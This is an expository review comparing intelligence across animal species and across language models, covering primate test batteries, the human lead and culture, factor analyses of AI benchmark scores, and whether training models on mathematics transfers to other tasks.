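When researchers give the same tests to animals of several species, the species' ranking often changes from one domain to another. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) analyzed results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. The tasks covered four domains: self-control, remembering where food was, following food as cups changed places, and choosing which cloth or string would pull food closer.

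| Domain | Species that did especially well |
|---|---|
| Self-control | Orangutans |
| Memory | Chimpanzees and bonobos |
| Following moved food | Chimpanzees and bonobos |
| Pulling food closer | Spider monkeys |

The great apes did not do better than the three monkey species overall. Differences between species that held across all four domains accounted for 17% of the total variance, and differences specific to a domain accounted for another 17%. The remaining 66% was mostly noise.

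Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly made up of separate abilities. Their figures are also consistent with a substantial general dimension. If a general factor accounts for half of the lasting variation between species in each domain, species' levels in any two domains correlate at 0.5, which is as strong as many correlations between human tests. If those levels also follow a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen species will be ahead of the other in all four domains about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the domains are unrelated. These estimates are rough because the study included only seven species.

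Some of the disagreement with Deaner and colleagues comes from the choice of species. All seven came from the upper part of the earlier ranking, which ran from lemurs to apes. Burkart and colleagues suggest that when species are so close in general ability, their specialties can hide the remaining differences. Amici and colleagues doubt that this explains their result and point instead to the choice of tasks. The earlier study included tool use, at which great apes excel, but almost no tests of self-control. The new data also have a weakness, because one person tested all the monkeys and others tested the apes. When Amici and colleagues analyzed only the monkeys, the domain-specific share was still 13%.

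Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues also found separate abilities in 2012, when they gave a broad battery of tests to long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. The two species differed in particular domains but not in overall level. The monkeys also did about as well as great apes on most tests. Chimpanzees did better than macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use.

The clearest specialists are animals whose survival depends on one ability. Leadbeater and Thornton describe chickadees, which have to find the food they store, as the textbook case of harsh environments selecting for spatial learning. They also discuss *Heliconius* butterflies, which fly long routes between flowers and have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies, but did no better in tests of learning by smell. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, point to grackles and New Caledonian crows, in which flexible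 behavior isn't associated with faster problem-solving or a larger brain. They warn that "general intelligence" can mean flexibility, learning or reasoning, and that an animal may have one without the others.

### Senses, hands and motivation

A species can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Fernandes and colleagues point out that species rely on different senses and differ in how much they care about food rewards and how well they tolerate frustration. Deaner and colleagues had to leave squirrel monkeys out of one comparison because most of the monkeys never tried to solve the problem. Amici and colleagues note that clear plastic confuses several species, which is a problem for any self-control test that uses a transparent barrier.

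Because of such problems, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that, after allowing for differences in senses, movement and motivation, there was not enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. This view is hard to refute, because a critic can always suggest another difference that the experimenters failed to control. Deaner and colleagues studied only primates, partly because most primates have good eyesight and useful hands. They also argue that if the same species does best on many different tests, a quirk of any one test is less likely to explain the result. This argument is weaker against a factor that affects every test, such as how calmly a species copes with captivity.

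Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject attempts to separate thinking from the body. They point out that babies who fail a hidden-object test can pass it when experimenters put weights on their arms or stand them up, which should make no difference if the test measures only what the babies know. In another experiment, researchers performed a sleight-of-hand trick for three species of monkey, and the monkeys' responses depended on whether they had opposable thumbs. On this view, intelligence is not a single quantity that evolution has put into different bodies.

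The objection is strong against a scale meant to measure thinking ability alone, but weaker against a comparison of what whole animals can do, because that comparison includes an ape's hands and a dolphin's sonar.

### How far humans are ahead

Humans are not better than other animals at every mental task. Dolphins can form a picture of their surroundings from echoes, squirrels remember more acorn sites than people could, and for a time it seemed that chimpanzees had a better memory for numbers.

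In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu could remember the positions of five numerals that appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second. Squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers they hid. He was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students. But Ayumu had practiced far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns in 2009, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson in 2010, found that people could match him after practice. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but it isn't good evidence that chimpanzees in general have better memories than people.

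The best-known direct comparison suggests that very young children are far ahead of apes in some abilities but not all. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues compared the overall scores of 32 orangutans with those of the chimpanzees and children whose individual differences they later analyzed. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities, and cause and effect. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on these, and both did better than orangutans. The social tasks tested learning by watching, communication, and understanding what others intend. Children did much better than either ape on these.

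Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans are not simply more intelligent in general. Fernandes and colleagues reply that a general difference between species should also produce larger gaps on tasks more closely related to general ability. Their reasoning is fair, but it explains this result only if the social tasks are the most closely related to general ability, and Fernandes and colleagues don't show that they are. A simpler objection is that human experimenters tested all three species, which may have given the children an advantage on the social tasks.

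The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average. Human adults do algebra, design bridges and plan decades ahead, and no other animal does any of these. Humans therefore match or outperform every other species on nearly all the kinds of tasks that definitions of superintelligence mention. The exceptions are mostly in the senses and in specialized memory.

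### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture

Some researchers think this lead comes less from individual brains than from culture. Each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little, so knowledge such as algebra can build up far beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people had long lived well. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked the local knowledge.

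Other animals also learn from one another, but their traditions rarely become more complex over time. The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes the difference to our ability to share and understand intentions, which he argued in a 1999 book is the only significant mental difference between humans and great apes. De Saint-Laurent (2015) objects in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* that Tomasello understates the social skills of apes.

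*Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (Claidière, Smith and colleagues, 2014) also suggests that the gap is narrower than it looks. Baboons copied patterns on a touchscreen, and each baboon's answers, including its mistakes, became the patterns for the next one to copy. Over many rounds, the patterns became more structured and the baboons copied them more accurately. This shows that baboons can take part in such a process, but because the researchers arranged who copied whom, it doesn't show that baboons would start one themselves.

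The main reply to the cultural explanation is that culture can't build up unless individuals can learn it. Chimpanzees that live with people for years don't learn engineering. Deaner and colleagues cite evidence that even great apes with extensive language training do no better than other great apes on nonsocial problems. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how culture and the ability to learn it could reinforce each other. If animals benefit from learning skills from others, natural selection favors larger brains and longer childhoods, which allow more culture.

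Octopuses solve problems and use tools although most of them live alone and die young, so social learning isn't necessary for every kind of intelligence. But no octopus inherits the discoveries of earlier ones. The best explanation of human power probably includes both individuals able to learn and improve a large body of knowledge and a society that preserves it. The claim that "we control the planet because we are smarter than gorillas" leaves out the role of society.

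### Kelly's line-up

Nobody can give a well-supported ranking of Kelly's four examples, the octopus, parrot, gorilla and dolphin. They differ so much in body and senses that researchers have not tested them all in the same way on a broad battery of tasks. Most of an octopus's neurons, for example, are in its arms, which keep exploring even after amputation. It is hard to think of a problem equally fair to an octopus and a dolphin.

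Other pairs are easier, and the answer depends on the pair:

| Pair | What the tests show | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human and chimpanzee | Humans lead on nearly all tasks | Human, with possible exceptions |
| Chimpanzee and long-tailed macaque | Chimpanzees led in all four domains in Amici and colleagues' study | Chimpanzee, on those domains |
| Chimpanzee and orangutan | Chimpanzees are better at memory, orangutans at self-control | Neither |
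| Orangutan and spider monkey | Orangutans are better at self-control, spider monkeys at pulling food closer | Neither |
| Octopus and dolphin | No broad shared battery | Unknown |

Even the ranking of chimpanzees and macaques is less certain than it seems, because Schmitt and colleagues found that the two species performed about equally on most tasks. A large evolutionary distance between two species doesn't guarantee that one will outperform the other, either. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares ravens with chimpanzees and orangutans on a version of Herrmann's battery. The ravens did about as well as the apes on most tasks, but worse on spatial ones.

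Cleaner fish have also outperformed apes on at least one task. In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues offered animals food on two plates and took one plate away if the animal ate from the other first. Adult cleaner fish learned to start with the plate that would disappear, and did better than chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins. Any ranking that puts chimpanzees above cleaner fish therefore has at least one exception. Cleaner fish face a similar choice on the reef, where some of the fish they clean will wait and others will swim off.

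## Correlations across benchmarks in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in some ways easier to test than animals, because hunger doesn't affect them and a researcher can give thousands of them identical questions. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark might contain graduate-level science questions, and another might contain tasks that require writing working computer code. Researchers look for a general factor by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then correlating the columns. The models stand in for people and the benchmarks for mental tests.

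Language models' scores on different benchmarks are almost always positively correlated, and the correlations are mostly stronger than in people. They are hard to interpret because models are a very unusual population.

### How models differ from people as test-takers

Factor analysis of human scores treats people as separate draws from a large population, but many language models are slightly altered copies of others. When David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed a public leaderboard in 2024, they cut its 3,862 entries to 591 to remove redundant ones.

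Krakauer points out that models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so two scores may correlate because the same pages helped with both tests. Companies know the benchmarks and try to raise their models' scores on them, whereas nobody designs children to do well on vocabulary tests. Kearns (2025) adds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing.

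Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), also do better on most tasks in a fairly predictable way, and people have no comparable design feature.

The most awkward difference is that newer models tend to score higher. Suppose twelve benchmarks are unrelated among models released on the same day, but newer models do better on all of them. If each benchmark correlates with release date at 0.7, any two of them correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The leading dimension then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.49 = 6.39 and accounts for 53% of the total variance, about as much as g does in people.

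Researchers can test whether release dates explain the correlations between benchmarks by subtracting from each score the value predicted from the model's release date, then checking which correlations remain.

### The first studies

Kearns credits Ryan Burnell and colleagues with the first factor analysis of language models, in 2023. They analyzed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks, and the correlation between tasks averaged 0.56. They settled on three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which means predicting the next words of a text. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the common variance, 33%, and models' scores on it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of their parameter count. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

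Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the total variance. They had hoped to sort the tests into the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model of that kind fit acceptably. Their final model had the general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and knowledge. They read the general factor as a sign of achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled crystallized knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid reasoning. On this reading, a language model that scores well across the tests has broad knowledge but may or may not be good at new problems.

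### One number for every model

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that gives each model a single capability score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the table, and fitted the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model half a unit below it should score 27%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks link them.

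On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues arbitrarily set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense puzzles, so the scale can show how far apart two models are but not whether one is twice as capable as the other.

Ho and colleagues assume, rather than find, that one number can summarize a model's ability. They say it can't fully describe a model and that they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on this number account for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores (R² = 0.81). The fit had already used those scores, so this figure somewhat overstates the predictions' accuracy.

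The capability number also predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, with an R² of 0.85. This is a more independent check, but both quantities have risen steadily, so they would correlate fairly well even if they were otherwise largely unrelated.

The prediction errors differ between model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, and at least one did worse than predicted on the coding benchmark. In an analysis of nearly the same data, this pattern appears as a separate component, called "Claudiness."

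### Whether the general factor is only size

Kearns tested whether model size could be producing the general factor. He used 4,395 downloadable models and 19 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm, keeping track of shuffled objects and working out which shape a piece of code draws. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up facts in a list.

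He then predicted each score from the model's parameter count and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. Size therefore accounts for some, but not most, of what the tasks share.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the dominant factor in his ordinary factor analysis is an illusory stand-in for size. That factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, while in his preferred model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the preferred model also stretches out the scores near the top and bottom of each task's range, because scores follow an S-shaped curve as language models grow. When Kearns made only that change and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. So the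 stretching seems to have split the dominant factor, and correcting for size made almost no difference to the split.

The factor could still be real if it is linked to model size. If larger models do better at nearly everything because they are larger, then size is a good candidate for the common cause of their scores. Psychologists have not agreed on such a cause for human g.

### Release date in the models of 2026

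Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied much more recent models. The scores come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each being one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks, and 96 configurations had scores on all of them. Four of the benchmarks are "economic" ones that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and multi-step banking requests. The others cover science questions, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions.

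Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. If every correlation were 0.79 and scores followed a bell curve, whichever of two random models did better on one benchmark would also do better on another about 79% of the time. One model would lead on all twelve benchmarks in roughly four pairs out of ten, compared with one pair in 2,048 if the benchmarks were unrelated.

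The first eigenvalue was 9.53, which is 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares each eigenvalue with those from tables of random numbers of the same size. Only the first eigenvalue exceeded its cutoff. The second was 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, which the second eigenvalue of a random table exceeds about 5% of the time.

Zhu's best-known figure, 74.5%, is the first factor's share of the common variance when three factors are extracted. Parallel analysis supports only one factor, but a single factor holds 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to get a more informative number. Release date alone predicts about half of the variance in models' scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505).

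#### What the adjustment removes

Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points. The actual drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed.

Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point matters much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no change and with a fall twice as large as the estimate. The threshold itself was also unreliable, because Zhu had set it after misreading Kearns as saying that correcting for size lowers the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%, a mistake Zhu later acknowledged.

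The result depends on what counts as one model. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each model, which left 89 models, the first factor's share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 percentage points.

Even a large and certain drop wouldn't show that the general factor is just an effect of release dates, because the adjustment also removes real progress, as Zhu stresses. Newer models have better training methods and more data. Suppose a single real ability accounts for 80% of the variance on each of twelve benchmarks, and the other 20% is specific to each benchmark. All the correlations are 0.8, and the leading dimension has (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12 = 82% of the total variance. Now suppose that release date predicts half of the variation in this ability. The adjustment removes 40 of the 80 percentage points of variance that the benchmarks share and leaves the 20 specific to each benchmark. The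 correlations fall to 40/60, or 0.67, and the leading dimension's share falls to 69%, even though the same single ability still accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

In Zhu's data, parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment for release date. Models that score high for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

Zhu extracted three factors from the adjusted scores anyway. They covered agentic work, in which a model carries out a job in many steps, academic knowledge, and hard physics. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, didn't belong clearly to any one factor. Its loadings, which measure how closely a benchmark is tied to each factor, were 0.32, 0.28 and 0.49. A coding benchmark that Zhu had not classed as economic loaded 0.82 on the agentic factor. The physics factor correlated with the other two at 0.67 and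 0.72, so the three factors look more like the broad abilities beneath human g than like separate talents.

#### Whether several factors predict better than one score

A second factor can be useful even if it is too weak to pass parallel analysis. To check for this, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only a model's average on those eleven, and the other used three factors.

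The average predicted the hidden scores very well, accounting for 77% of their variance, compared with 81% for the three factors. The three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is nearly four percentage points of a benchmark's variance because the scores are standardized. This gain is small, but it is probably not due to chance in which models were sampled.

The three factors' advantage over the average depends on the statistical method. Those results come from a linear learner, which predicts a score by adding up weighted inputs. Zhu also tried two tree learners, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average is above some cutoff. With these, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, and by much more, with errors larger by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree learners were less accurate to begin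 with, and 96 models may be too few for them to find good cutoffs with three inputs. That is a reason to trust the linear result more, but the advantage isn't very secure if it disappears when the method changes.

The gain also doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a special ability. The three factors improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks too, by slightly more on average. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the eleven used to predict it still included the other three. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

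### What the usual benchmarks leave out

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This agrees well with Zhu's result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis.

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that these benchmarks miss some basic abilities. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the model has to complete a pattern. In a spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already shown to be empty. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, it has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and detect when the rule changes.

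A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks, so mostly the same models did well on both. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that their tests measure abilities beyond the general factor. That may be right, but ten models are too few to establish it. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and only six of the models had scores on ARC-AGI-2.

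Models did better, sometimes much better, when a task came as text than as pictures. On one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information was also given in words. The format made no significant difference for people on this test. People had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models were given the full history and still made mistakes in using it.

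Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on roughly the same versions of the tasks as people did. For the other eight, the order of difficulty was unrelated to the human order or reversed. This is a problem for Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' way of ranking perfectly general minds, which requires the same order of difficulty for all of them. A strong general factor among models shows only that the same models tend to do well across benchmarks, not that they share an order of difficulty.

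#### Creative tasks

Standard benchmarks also mostly ignore creativity. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave 83 models 67 sets of creative tasks in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humor. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six domains.

That percentage is high partly because each domain score is an average over many sets of tasks, and averages correlate more strongly than their parts. If any two of the 67 sets correlated at only 0.25, averages of eleven sets would correlate at 0.79, and the leading dimension of six such averages would account for 82% of the variance. In the same data, the leading dimension of the 67 separate sets would account for only 26%.

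Beaty and colleagues also gave five tasks to both people and models. The best person did better than the best model, but creativity was significantly more general in the models, meaning that success on one task predicted success on the others better for models than for people. The averaging can't explain this difference, since both groups did the same tasks. The range of models could explain it, because a group that runs from weak models to very strong ones will show high correlations on almost anything.

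### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor among models peaked around 2023 and has weakened since. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the table empty, and divided the models into four periods. For four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the results were:

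| Period | Models with all four scores | Leading dimension's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the second period all the companies took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more data. Later they began to specialize, and some built models that reason at length before answering.

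The 64% can't support this interpretation because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ from their own average in at most three independent ways, so three dimensions account for all the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the leading dimension would account for about 60% of the variance on average, which is close to the observed 64%. A strong general factor could also produce 64% if the four models happened to be uneven. Krakauer acknowledges that there is too little data for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive.

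Krakauer's better argument compares the two middle periods, between which the share fell from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. He says improvement over time can't explain the fall because each period was short, so models must have become less alike in their abilities.

Seven models are still very few, and there are other explanations. One is that the later models were closer together in overall strength. In the example with twelve benchmarks, a single ability produced correlations of 0.8. If a later group of models varies only half as much in that ability, the variance due to it falls to a quarter, from 80 parts to 20, while the variance specific to each benchmark stays at 20. The correlations then drop to 0.5, even though the models work the same way. Another explanation is that average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Some models were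 getting close to full marks, so their scores had little room to differ.

Krakauer also claims that there are trade-offs between abilities beneath the general factor. His evidence is that after he removed the leading dimension from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a dimension on which all the benchmarks count about equally forces each model's leftover scores to add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below expectation on others. With five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −1/4 even if there were no trade-offs. The individual pairs are more interesting, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

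When Krakauer pooled 19 models and adjusted for release date, the leading dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Zhu's snapshot contains many more models, most of them newer than any of Krakauer's, and its leading dimension accounts for 79% of the variance before adjustment. The benchmarks are different, so the general factor may still have been stronger in 2023, but it has not collapsed since then.

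### Why studies find different numbers of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
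| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The largest number of factors is eight, which Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found among 60 models on 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They named the factors after the tasks most closely tied to each: general language understanding, entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and bias, long documents, following instructions, specialist questions, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors often cut across subject matter. Arithmetic shared a factor with a task on faithful summaries, apparently because both require exactness, while two sets of factual questions fell under different factors. Maimon and colleagues also compare two models that have nearly the same rating from human users (1322 and 1316) but quite different profiles on the eight factors.

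Much of the difference between Maimon and colleagues' eight factors and Zhu's single factor comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 (Kaiser's rule) and also aimed to cover 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are many tests and few models. Even a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would give more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. A target of 85% can also require several factors even when the first is much larger than the rest. On Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both give one factor, while another common criterion, which adds factors when the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity, gives four.

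Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated, so if a general ability affects all 44 tasks, their analysis has to divide it among the eight factors. Zhu let the factors correlate for this reason. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is a compromise for their set of tasks rather than the one correct number.

Parallel analysis is stricter, but its threshold depends on the sample size. With Zhu's 96 models and 12 benchmarks, a second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57 to count as a factor. With Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 tasks, random eigenvalues rarely exceed about 1.1. A second dimension with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would therefore count as a factor in Kearns's study but as noise in Zhu's. Kearns may have found five factors where Zhu found one partly because he had enough models to detect weak factors.

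The first factor also looks stronger when the sample mixes old and new models, or tiny and huge ones, than when it contains only close competitors. Someone choosing between the top three models on a leaderboard therefore can't assume that a correlation of 0.79 across the whole leaderboard will hold among those three. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window for a similar reason.

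No analysis can find a factor for something the benchmarks don't test. A battery with only one coding benchmark has no coding factor, because a factor needs several tests with something in common. Adding three more coding benchmarks may well produce one. An overall score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight their method gives its contents, although the split adds no new information about the models.

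Most of the batteries so far consist of tasks that a model can do in text. Zhu left out the only image benchmark with enough scores to qualify, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66, and Beaty and colleagues analyzed only their text tasks. None of these studies includes folding laundry, Goldfeder and colleagues' example, so we can't infer from the general factor whether a model that is good at physics problems would be good at folding laundry.

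## Whether improving an AI at one task improves it at others

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This may be because one ability affects all the scores. Or developers may work on each skill separately and put more work into every skill of their best models, much as rich buyers get houses with both more floor area and better kitchens.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent." If the deep hypothesis is true, developers can only raise one underlying ability, so a model that improves at one task improves at all of them. If the contingent hypothesis is true, developers have to do unrelated work for each ability, and they do it because customers want models with many abilities.

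Benchmark scores look much the same whether a shared ability or the developer's budget makes them correlate. Suppose ten skills are unrelated except that the developer's budget accounts for half of the variance in each. Any two skills then correlate at 0.5, and the leading dimension accounts for 55% of the total variance. A single ability that accounted for half of the variance in each skill would produce exactly the same correlations.

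Epoch AI examined the variance that the general dimension leaves unexplained, which was about half of the total in its data. The largest remaining component was borderline, about as large as random data might produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at simulated office work and at operating a computer, but weak at video questions, visual physics and the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

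Anthropic has concentrated on coding and other agent tasks. If that work had raised a single underlying ability, Claude should also have become exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent hypothesis. Its analysis filled in each model's missing scores using scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the Claude models look more alike than they are.

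Developers pay heavily for training tasks from particular industries. They may do so because practice at one task doesn't improve a model at everything, or because the benefits of these tasks spread widely. To find out, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on others.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Most of these experiments take a model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it a little further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right.

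In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning by using each to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 28% to 50% with imitation and to 54% with reinforcement learning. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, imitation lowered the average from 46% to 21%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53%.

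They explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning used a different word from the original model's first choice in 14 places, compared with 158 for the model trained by imitation. Many of the new words from the model trained by imitation were "Wait" and "Hmm," which belong in a mathematics solution but not in an email.

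Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. Their results are less tidy. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen: before | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gemma: before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
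| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on six. Gemma improved on only four, but it also barely improved at mathematics, so there was little gain to transfer. After imitation training, Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 and Gemma got worse on all of them.

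Some of these changes are probably not changes in ability. After imitation, Qwen scored 0% on one set of science questions but gained 14 points on GPQA, which also tests science. The model had learned to write very long solutions, and it probably scored 0% because the researchers cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on that test, compared with about 32,000 on GPQA.

Gains can be misleading in the same way. Huan and colleagues report that a model's score on a planning test rose from 11% to 65% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues got 66% after similar training, but they measured the untrained model at 54%. Most of the gain reported by Huan and colleagues therefore seems to come from how they tested the untrained model.

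Researchers also dispute whether imitation must transfer badly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on other subjects first falls, then recovers and improves as training continues, so a short experiment can make imitation look worse than it is. Training on detailed, checked solutions consistently helped, and training on poor ones hurt. The models became less safe even as their reasoning improved. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) report that imitation can transfer as well as reinforcement learning does if the training data are suitable.

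### A model of why training transfers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of these mixed results. They treat each solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Reinforcement learning makes the model favor strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that look similar to the model. In the limit of long training, the model uses only the favored strategies, in the same proportions as before. If executing a suitable strategy always succeeds, the chance of solving a new problem becomes

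P(favored and suitable) / P(favored),

where both probabilities describe the model before training.

Suppose that on a new problem the untrained model tries algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30% and a diagram 20%, and that only trial and error works, so it succeeds 30% of the time. Training that leaves only algebra and trial and error, in the same ratio, raises its success rate to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, while training that leaves only algebra lowers it to zero. Imitation is riskier in this account because it strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that gets the right answer.

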